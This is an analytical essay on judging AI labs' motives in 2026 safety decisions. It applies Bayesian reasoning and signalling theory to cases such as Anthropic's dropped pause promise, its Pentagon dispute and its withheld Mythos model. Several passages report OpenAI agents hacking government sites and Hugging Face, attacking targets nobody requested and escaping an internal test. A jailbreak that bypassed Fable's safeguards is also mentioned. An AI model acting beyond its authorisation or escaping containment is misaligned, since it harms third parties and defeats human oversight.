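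This makes mixed motives more likely than pure belief or pure calculation. A lab with thousands of employees attracts people who worry about AI, raises money from investors who want a return, and hires lobbyists whose job is to avoid expensive laws. The safety policies it adopts will usually be ones that most of these groups can accept. On this view, the general appeals in Amodei's essays reveal less about Anthropic's motives than two details of its draft bill: who pays the auditor and which state laws the bill overrides.

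### Whether a speaker gains, and whether the claim is true

Much of the argument about motives confuses whether a person gains by saying that AI is dangerous with whether AI is dangerous. A roofer who says that your roof leaks wants your money, but the roof may still leak. His motive is a good reason to check the ceiling before believing him, but it doesn't show that the roof is sound.

If a lab would warn of danger whether or not the danger was real, because warnings benefit it, then its warning carries no information and listeners should keep whatever view they already held. Such a warning isn't evidence that AI is safe, although Trump's "hoax" posts treated it that way. Suspicion about motive should reduce the weight given to a lab's word, but not the weight given to evidence that others can check. For example, the evaluation lab Transluce revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked American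 and Australian government websites. Transluce works with the big labs, so it is not fully independent, but people could learn of the incident without relying on what OpenAI says.

The same test applies to people who oppose regulation. Nvidia sells the chips on which the labs train their models, so a slowdown would cost it sales. Nvidia accused Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source", as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. In September 2026 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took a phone call from Trump on stage at a conference and told him there had been too much alarmism about AI. Sacks and Andreessen are both venture capitalists. Meta planned to spend $65 million on politics in the midterms before it withdrew $25 million, according to reporting that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand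 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, Amodei dismisses opponents who sit on "20 trillion dollars of capital".

This does not prove them wrong, any more than Anthropic's valuation proves Amodei wrong. Open models let small companies work without paying a frontier lab, whether or not Nvidia profits. Yandle's model fits this side equally well, because programmers who believe in free access to technology make the principled case while investors and chip makers provide most of the money. Some companies have interests on both sides. OpenAI's chief executive called for regulation in September 2026, a year after reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure supporters of SB 53.

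### Did someone orchestrate Coxon's resignation?

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned because both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. According to Muse, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10 percent.

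Sacks and others saw a campaign, and Muse lays out their evidence. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his own post. Calvin, Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network all shared the post within 15 minutes. Sanders, who had announced his bill to pause AI development five days earlier, cited Coxon the next morning. More evidence came out on 24 September, when the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. had been arranging interviews for him. Its reporters had two sources and had seen an email in which the firm tried to book him for 9 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Coxon had answered "Not at all" when asked on Fox News whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

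The word "orchestrated" covers several claims. The claim that people helped Coxon prepare the publicity is well supported. An exclusive interview takes planning, Kokotajlo says he advised Coxon before the resignation, and Coxon says he made the decision alone and then sought advice from friends and members of the safety community. His answer on Fox is hard to reconcile with the email. He may have thought the question was about his decision to resign, but neither he nor the firm had answered Pirate Wires' questions when it published.

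There is almost no evidence that Anthropic or its investors planned the resignation. Sacks suggested that Coxon may have joined the company already intending to leave in this way. Muse, who agrees with Sacks on most things, calls this an allegation and declines to rely on it. Coxon accused Anthropic of behaving irresponsibly two months before it sold shares to the public, which would be an odd way to help the company. The labs did use his post to draw attention to their own safety work, but they could have done so without arranging the resignation. The communications firm is not reliable evidence of a single camp either, since its clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, and Gebru, who considers such talk a distraction.

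None of this affects what Coxon said about the technology, because a publicist can help a forecast reach more people but can't change how likely it is to come true. He revealed no secret documents, and when Wired asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners he said "No, not yet". In his post he testified that people inside the labs are frightened, which Hubinger supported under his own name, and forecast that they have reason to be.

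### Calvin and Amodei on Anthropic's record

The leaked bill led Calvin to ask what kind of company Anthropic really was. He listed nine things it had recently done, and Amodei answered at length. Mowshowitz published most of the exchange in his newsletter, thezvi.

| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks; heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business and began before his call for a slower pace |
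| A new version of its safety policy without the promise to slow or stop alone; a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | The company needs flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that blamed Claude's hacking incidents on misconfiguration, later withdrawn in part; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | The company could have handled these better |

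Amodei offered his own list. Anthropic supported SB 53 when that was politically risky. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that they annoy biologists, and competitors advertise looser ones. It had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, and he thinks the delay lost it much of a several-month lead. It fell out with the Pentagon, and it supports limits on chip exports to China against the wishes of partners it depends on. He wrote that these sacrifices far outweigh Calvin's list. The exchange was friendly, and Amodei said something would be wrong if people did not criticise a company like his almost every day.

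Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were real, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did. Some items are also ambiguous, such as export controls, which hurt Anthropic's relations with chip makers but also hurt its Chinese competitors.

The two lists are hard to compare because they mostly cover different situations. Amodei's shows Anthropic giving up money for safety when the decision is its own. Calvin's more serious items concern rules that would bind Anthropic against its will: the promise it dropped, the framework without binding rules and the bill that would make it hard for a government to intervene. A company can be sincere about the danger and still trust itself more than any regulator. In Amodei's favour, SB 53 does bind Anthropic, and in June he publicly asked for the government to have the power to block models. But the draft bill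 then put so many conditions on that power that Mowshowitz doubts the government could use it in time. Cimino says the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, so the next version of the bill will be a fairer test of the company than either list.

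## What can a safety decision reveal about motive?

Calvin and Amodei mostly agree about what Anthropic did but disagree about what it shows. Bayesian reasoning, which revises beliefs by the rules of probability, helps identify the source of such a disagreement. One person may have trusted the lab more to begin with, or the two may differ about how much more likely a sincere lab is than a self-interested one to act as the lab did.

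We assume for now that there are only two kinds of lab. A sincere lab takes a safety decision because it believes the risk is serious, while a purely self-interested lab takes it only if it expects to profit.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. An observer who is 80 percent confident that a lab is sincere has odds of 4 to 1, and one who is 20 percent confident has odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a decision counts as evidence. It is the probability that a sincere lab would take the decision, divided by the probability that a self-interested lab would. Bayes' rule connects the two:

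odds after the decision = odds before the decision × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the lab's sincerity, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has a record of labs with known motives from which to estimate real ones. Observer A is initially 80 percent confident that a lab is sincere, and observer B is 20 percent confident. The lab then publishes a warning about its own technology, which requires little sacrifice. Both observers think a sincere lab had a 60 percent chance of doing this and a self-interested lab a 40 percent chance, so each multiplies their odds that the lab is sincere by 60/40, or 1.5. A's odds rise from 4 to 6, a probability of about 86 percent, and the same calculation raises B's probability to about 27 percent.

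| What the lab does | Chance if sincere | Chance if self-interested | Ratio | A, from 80% | B, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap warning | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 86% | 27% |
| Costly action | 60% | 10% | 6 | 96% | 60% |
| Cheap warning that B suspects is marketing | 60% | A: 40%; B: 80% | A: 1.5; B: 0.75 | 86% | 16% |

The warning leaves the two observers almost as far apart as before. The costly action narrows the gap from 60 points to 36, and B now thinks the lab is probably sincere. On these numbers, five warnings would be enough to match this effect, but only if each were independent evidence. Five essays by the same chief executive are not independent, because a lab that publishes one for marketing reasons will probably publish the rest.

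### How one warning can drive two people apart

In the last row of the table, B thinks a self-interested lab is more likely than a sincere one to issue warnings, because warnings attract investors. The same warning lowers B's trust and raises A's, though neither has reasoned incorrectly.

Psychologists call this belief polarisation, and many have treated it as irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it can result from applying the rules of probability correctly. In one example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

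People who disagree about what produces the evidence can draw opposite conclusions from it. Jern and his co-authors proved that people can diverge even if they agree completely about how the evidence arises, as long as it also depends on another fact they disagree about. In the chess game, that fact is the colour of Smith's pieces.

For a lab, the further fact could be whether warnings are good for business. Suppose A and B agree that a sincere lab has a 60 percent chance of issuing a warning whether or not warnings pay, and that a self-interested lab has a 90 percent chance if they pay and a 30 percent chance if they don't. A puts the chance that warnings pay at one in six, and B puts it at five in six. Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance that a self-interested lab issues a warning is 40 percent for A and 80 percent for B, as in the table.

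The observers therefore disagree about the lab's character partly because they disagree about whether warnings help or hurt sales, which evidence could settle. If both learned that warnings hurt sales, the ratio would be 2 for both, and the next warning would raise their trust in the lab. It would lower their trust if they learned that warnings help sales. Baker's complaint about the data-centre backlash is evidence about how warnings affect sales.

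A case from nuclear power resembles the disclosure of an AI incident. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same account of a real breakdown that the operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was not. Nobody knows what Plous's participants assumed, but Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and looked at whether the safeguards held, while opponents may have regarded any breakdown as a sign of danger.

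Rational divergence does not seem to be very rare. The same researchers generated thousands of random situations with a third factor of this kind, and between about 5 and 12 percent produced it. In their experiment, 417 people judged which class of invented disease a patient had and then saw two contradictory test results. For some participants, one result pointed to a common disease and the other to a very rare one, which gave them good reason to dismiss the second as an error and grow more confident in their first opinion. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43 percent grew more confident, compared with 22 percent in a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident. The researchers call this "qualified support", which seems fair, since many participants did not reason as the theory recommends.

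Standard Bayesian assumptions also limit B's suspicion, because they rule out polarisation that a person can predict in advance (Dorst, *Rational Polarization*). If B expects a warning to lower their trust in a lab, silence has to raise it. On B's numbers, a sincere lab has a 40 percent chance of staying silent and a self-interested lab has a 20 percent chance, so silence should raise B's confidence that the lab is sincere from 20 to 33 percent. Some critics treat a lab's warnings as marketing and its silence as recklessness, and lower their opinion of its sincerity in both cases. Under the standard assumptions, these critics are not learning from what the lab does. Dorst rejects those assumptions and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational, but a critic who relies on his argument has to give up the simple model used here.

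### What makes a signal separate the two types

The distinction between the cheap warning and the costly action comes from signalling theory. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can identify productive workers when they cannot observe productivity at the time of hiring. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* and the others *y*/2, counting effort as well as money.

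Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone who has a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. The education costs less productive workers *y\**, so they will not get it if *y\** is greater than the extra pay of 1. It costs more productive workers *y\**/2, so they will get it if *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though the education itself is useless.

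A signal separates the groups when it is harder for one to send than for the other. A signal can be very hard to send and still carry no information if it is equally hard for both types. Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone gets the education because anyone without it would look unproductive, so the employer learns nothing from it. The same may happen with safety policies. Publishing a safety framework may distinguish a lab when no other lab has one, but it stops doing so once they all do. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that the meaning of AI developers' signals depends on how a community uses them as well as on their literal content.

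Spence's numbers also fit a lab deciding whether to withhold a model. Suppose a reputation for sincerity is worth 1 to any lab, because it helps with customers, recruits and regulators. A self-interested lab and a sincere lab would each lose 1.5 in revenue by withholding the model, but the sincere lab values preventing the harm it expects at 0.75. If withholding earns the reputation, the sincere lab comes out 0.25 ahead, so it withholds the model. The self-interested lab would end up 0.5 behind, so it releases the model.

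Now suppose that withholding the model also brings either lab benefits worth 0.6, such as publicity, customers for a restricted version, or a new rule that keeps out rivals. The self-interested lab's cost falls to 0.9, which is less than the value of the reputation, so it withholds the model too, and observers can no longer tell the two labs apart. They still could if the benefits were worth only 0.4, because the self-interested lab would then release the model. Critics who point out that a lab gained from its restraint therefore also need to show that the gain was large enough to make a self-interested lab do the same.

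In the Bayesian example, side benefits make a self-interested lab more likely to take the costly action. If B puts that chance at 50 percent instead of 10 percent, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.2, and B's confidence rises from 20 percent to 23 percent instead of to 60 percent.

The benefits a lab gets from a safety decision are often hard to measure. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a 244-page report on the model and gave selected technology partners access, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic gave up general sales for a time but gained attention and closer ties with those partners, and outsiders don't have the figures to tell which was worth more.

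### The kinds of cost a lab can pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies signalling theory to governments and companies that develop AI. It uses four types of costly signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), a study of international politics. Quek sorted the signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

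| Type | How the cost works | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The sender pays later, but only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | The sender pays at once, whatever it does later | Building facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | The sender pays later, whatever it does | Continued verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | The sender pays at once but can recover some of it by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

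CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. That describes tying hands well, but it fits building a testing facility less well, because the lab has spent the money even if it later ignores the results. That spending may show that the lab cared about testing at the time, but it gives the lab no new reason to keep its word.

In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. These experiments were about relations between states, so they are only a rough guide to how people judge companies.

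One of CSET's examples shows how difficult it is to measure a lab's costs. The report treats Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its first Claude model, which it had before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, as an installment cost that showed restraint. Amodei later called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). That is plausible, since ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. But nobody knows how an earlier Claude would have sold, and Amodei benefits if people believe the sacrifice was large. The report also met with suspicion. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman complained to her that it criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic.

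A company's losses are more believable when an opponent imposes them. The Pentagon, which had no interest in making Anthropic look principled, designated the company a supply-chain risk during their dispute over military use. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Even so, the penalty is evidence of Anthropic's motives only if the company expected something like it when it refused the Pentagon's terms, or could have escaped it by giving in and chose not to.

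Motive is harder to infer from costly behaviour when being trusted brings very large gains. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk and installment costs would work badly. An aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from being left alone until it had the technology, so it would accept those costs and break its promise afterwards. The same argument applies to a lab that expects vast profits or great power from advanced AI. Such a lab could afford years of expensive good behaviour if this kept regulators away. Tying hands avoids the problem only if the penalty for breaking the promise is larger than the gain from breaking it.

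Observers differ in how readily they believe a costly signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested signals of resolve on members of Israel's parliament and on the public. Both sunk costs and tied hands worked, but how credible they looked depended on the observer's existing dispositions. Observers also misjudge motives in ways that violate Bayes' rule, and experiments have measured some of these biases.

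### Mixed motives, factions and honest mistakes

The model simplifies by dividing labs into two kinds, when most real labs have mixed motives. If a lab gives up $1 billion in revenue by withholding an AI model, outsiders learn that its combined reasons were worth at least that much to it, but not how much of that value came from concern for safety. They learn more from decisions in which the motives conflict, such as an expensive precaution that the lab never advertises, or support for a rule that would bind the lab and spare its rivals.

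A lab's motives can also change with the people in charge. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and the company then took him back. An observer who inferred OpenAI's character from either event would have been poorly prepared for the other. Patell and Guest use the term "type shift" to describe how a credible signal loses its value if the decision-makers or their aims change. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 is therefore weaker evidence about the much larger company that listed its shares in 2026.

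Finally, a sincere lab can be wrong about the danger. To judge whether a withheld model is dangerous, an observer needs a different likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the lab is to withhold a dangerous model than a harmless one. Suppose a sincere but nervous lab withholds 90 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones. Its ratio is 1.5, so an observer who thought a model had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous should move only to 27 percent when the lab withholds it. If a self-interested lab with excellent tests and a great fear of being sued withholds 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, its ratio is 8, and the same observer should move to 67 percent.

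## How were the contested safety decisions of 2026 read?

OpenAI withheld a model on safety grounds long before Anthropic did. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write passable news stories. It published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. OpenAI had no product to sell, so it gave up little by waiting. Some researchers accused it of seeking headlines and complained that nobody could check its fears without the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University trained a model of the same size. OpenAI released its own in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics took this as proof of hype, but OpenAI had described the staged release as practice for more dangerous models, so the model's harmlessness was consistent with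 both accounts. Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time and Clark ran its policy work, so some of the people whose motives outsiders questioned in 2026 had faced similar suspicion in 2019.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. No other company had such a policy when Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic originally wrote that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities advanced faster than its safety procedures.

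Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February without that promise. Anthropic replaced it with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates, and with regular Risk Reports that have a procedure for outside review. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

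Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed Washington, where it saw little interest in safety rules.

Dropping a promise does not reduce revenue, so the damage to Anthropic was mainly to its reputation. City AM thought the company was protecting its position against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* welcomed the new reports but judged them far weaker than the old commitment. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, called it hypocritical for Anthropic to warn of catastrophe while revising its safety commitments ahead of a stock-market listing. GovAI was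 more sympathetic. It preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also admitted that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. His defence answers the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that for more than two years Anthropic had a reputation for being bound by a policy it could change at any time.

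Anthropic has since done some of what it promised instead. According to its record of changes, in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met a goal it had chosen for itself, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic itself judged that the system did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounties.

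The best evidence came in November, when Anthropic delayed training a new model without waiting for its rivals. The delay counts against the view that it gave up on restraint in February. It also weakens Kaplan's argument, since the company evidently could slow down alone, at least for six weeks. But in February outsiders did lose the ability to say in advance when the company would have to slow down.

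### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. The administration wanted contracts that allowed "all lawful uses", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026). In the last week of February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company a few days to agree. If it refused, it could lose its contracts and be labelled a supply-chain risk, which would restrict its defence work. City AM reported that the government might also use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president compel companies to supply what the country needs. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon applied the label in early March.

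Anthropic argued that surveillance on this scale threatens democracy and that present AI is too unreliable to kill people without human control. Almost forty employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, told the court in a brief that they shared these concerns. The Pentagon also had a serious argument, which was that elected officials and the law decide what a democracy's army may do, and a supplier that adds its own conditions takes some of that decision away from them. Trump was less measured, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

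Hegseth made the threat before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew it risked the penalty and could have avoided it by giving in. The designation is therefore evidence about its motives. In his October reply to Calvin, published by thezvi, Amodei wrote that the public stance could have seriously damaged the company's future. He has an interest in saying so, but a firm that sells to large businesses plainly risks a lot when the government labels it a danger.

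Anthropic also benefited. On 27 February Altman announced that OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon, which he said contained the same protections Anthropic had asked for. Many people did not believe him. Removals of the ChatGPT app jumped 295 percent overnight, and OpenAI's head of hardware resigned in protest. Some of those users presumably moved to Claude. Anthropic is unlikely to have planned on this, since it could not have known that its main rival would sign at that moment and anger its own customers.

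The government's motives are harder to defend on the evidence. Its two threats contradicted each other, since a government might reasonably compel a company to supply something essential or exclude it as unsafe, but hardly both. If Altman described his contract correctly, the Pentagon also accepted from OpenAI the limits it had refused from Anthropic, which suggests it objected to the company more than to the terms. If he did not, the Pentagon was consistent and OpenAI misled the public. The preliminary injunction that Anthropic won in March is evidence for the first possibility, because American judges normally grant one only to a party with a good chance of winning. It was not a final judgment, and the dispute continued into June. By October Amodei was writing that he did not want to "re-ignite conflict".

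### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave a preview of the model to a limited group of partners so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Amodei says that many companies made these repairs. The limited release led to the lost lead that he described to Calvin.

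Altman called Anthropic's announcement "fear-based marketing". He had a point, since saying that a security product is too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. But OpenAI then restricted access to its own security tool. Altman could say that he objected to Anthropic's tone and not its caution, but an outsider who accepted his description of Anthropic would have reason to apply it to OpenAI as well.

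Sacks said Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem, meaning that it had warned of danger too often to be believed. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, said instead that the country had a "cyber" problem, not a "Mythos" problem, because other labs would soon have models with the same abilities. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reports both remarks in his newsletter Hyperdimensional and agrees with Michael.

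Within about three weeks, Sacks argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly as capable as Mythos. He praised OpenAI for making it widely available and said it might be the first such model "that defenders actually get to use". This is a reasonable argument for wide release, since most people who defend computer networks do not work for Anthropic's chosen partners, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the abilities were a false alarm.

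If Sacks was right about GPT-5.5, Anthropic's decision to withhold its model gave defenders only a few weeks before a comparable one went on sale. That would make the decision less useful, but it would also be mildly favourable evidence about Anthropic's motive. A company that withheld a model only for publicity would have had good reason to release it as soon as a competitor sold a comparable one, but Anthropic waited until June. It may have had other commercial reasons to wait, such as a shortage of the computing power needed to serve a large model to everyone.

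### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the next case, the government made the decision and outsiders questioned its motive. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a commercial version of Mythos with strict safeguards against misuse. Around the same time, Amodei published an essay asking for mandatory tests and stronger government powers over dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 10 June 2026). Soon afterwards, the government blocked one of Anthropic's models.

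According to Ball, a few days after the release, officials learned of a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, and they told Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic did not, and the government then imposed export controls that barred anyone who was not a "US person" from using Fable or Mythos, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check whether its customers were US persons, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide. By some accounts it also stopped using them internally, because some of its employees are foreign.

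The government said it was concerned about the jailbreak, but Ball could find no published order or explanation. He did not know which officials had acted, how serious the jailbreak was or how clearly they had described it to Anthropic. The decision cost the government little money but contradicted its own policy. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order to create a voluntary 30-day testing programme for frontier models. That part of the order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, and the programme did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable.

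An official acting in good faith could have been alarmed, because Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general use, and then someone got past part of its protection. Ball makes this case by imagining a drug company that boasts of its caution but, when a few patients are hospitalised, explains that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The government in his story bans the drug, and Ball can't tell whether it wants a remedy, an apology or the feeling of having dominated a disobedient company.

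He also blames Anthropic. He thinks the company was naive to release such a model without explicit approval, whatever the law said, while it was still fighting the Pentagon and supporting Democratic candidates. He writes that many people in Washington saw the release of Mythos so soon after the Pentagon dispute as a private company developing a weapon against the government. But this account attributes the suspension to Anthropic's identity rather than to the size of the gap in its safeguards.

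Later events have not settled the matter. Anthropic was releasing a newer version, Fable 5.2, by 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in Tech Trenches, a software engineer's newsletter. Either a repaired jailbreak or a political bargain could have led to that release. The government's treatment of other labs is a more useful comparison. When OpenAI's agents broke into two outside companies in July, the pause that followed was OpenAI's own choice, according to Axios. The cases differ, since Fable was on public sale and OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, but a government worried mainly about cyberattacks had at least as much reason to intervene in OpenAI's case.

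### The September essay

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

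Amodei wanted labs to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to coordinate on standards and speed, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators access. Under the other two proposals its rivals would slow down too, so it would lose little ground to them. Amodei presented this as an advantage, but it also means the essay was closer to a warning than to a sacrifice.

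Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He also wrote that labs could start without the antitrust exemption Amodei wanted, which made the proposal look less like the cartel Sacks had described. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slower pace, and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control the field. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found views of the proposal ranging from a marketing ploy before the listing to a measure far too weak for the danger.

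The marketing explanation doesn't easily account for what Altman said the same day. He told Fortune that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, and gave safety as the reason, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year* (2026). If alarm about AI raises the price of a lab's shares, OpenAI had a reason to sell them then rather than wait. But it may have given up little by waiting, because its finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing would probably come in 2027, or sooner if business kept improving.

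Two governments rejected the essay for opposite reasons. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump treated warnings like Amodei's as a hoax that would help China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" intended to keep China out of advanced AI and its governance. The Chinese complaint has some basis in the text, since Amodei wanted to preserve America's lead and keep restricting chip sales to China. Trump's complaint would be a fairer objection to a slowdown by America alone, which Amodei had not proposed.

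### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decisions that autumn followed known failures. Altman called the break-in at Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it forced the company to pause training. The pause lasted just over two weeks, after which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users. In late September it again paused training of its most advanced models.

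On 28 September, OpenAI then halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up sales of a product close to release, although nobody outside the company knows how much those sales would have been worth.

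OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois cited the training pause when reporters asked about the company's motives. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who saw a bid for investors, made no exception for OpenAI, and neither did Kokotajlo.

The incidents make it easier to believe that OpenAI saw a real problem, but they are weaker evidence of whether it cared about the public or itself. A company whose agents have just attacked strangers would want to stop them even if it feared only lawsuits and hostile senators. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of concern for the public because, according to KTVU, the objections came from inside the company before the model was released. But another escape would have been ruinous for a lab already under scrutiny, so a purely self-interested OpenAI might well have shelved the model too.

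### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and power to hold back models whose abilities outrun their safeguards. He also described what Anthropic had done on its own:

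- It moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.
- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, a decision that Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports.
- It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make the next ones more capable, with an exception for safety work.
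- It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Rivals did not slow down with him. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

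The evaluator METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if all progress at the company had stopped for six weeks, which it did not, the remaining 46 weeks at double the old speed would have brought almost 1.8 times as much progress as the previous year. The delay can put Anthropic at a disadvantage in a close race while doing little to slow the technology.

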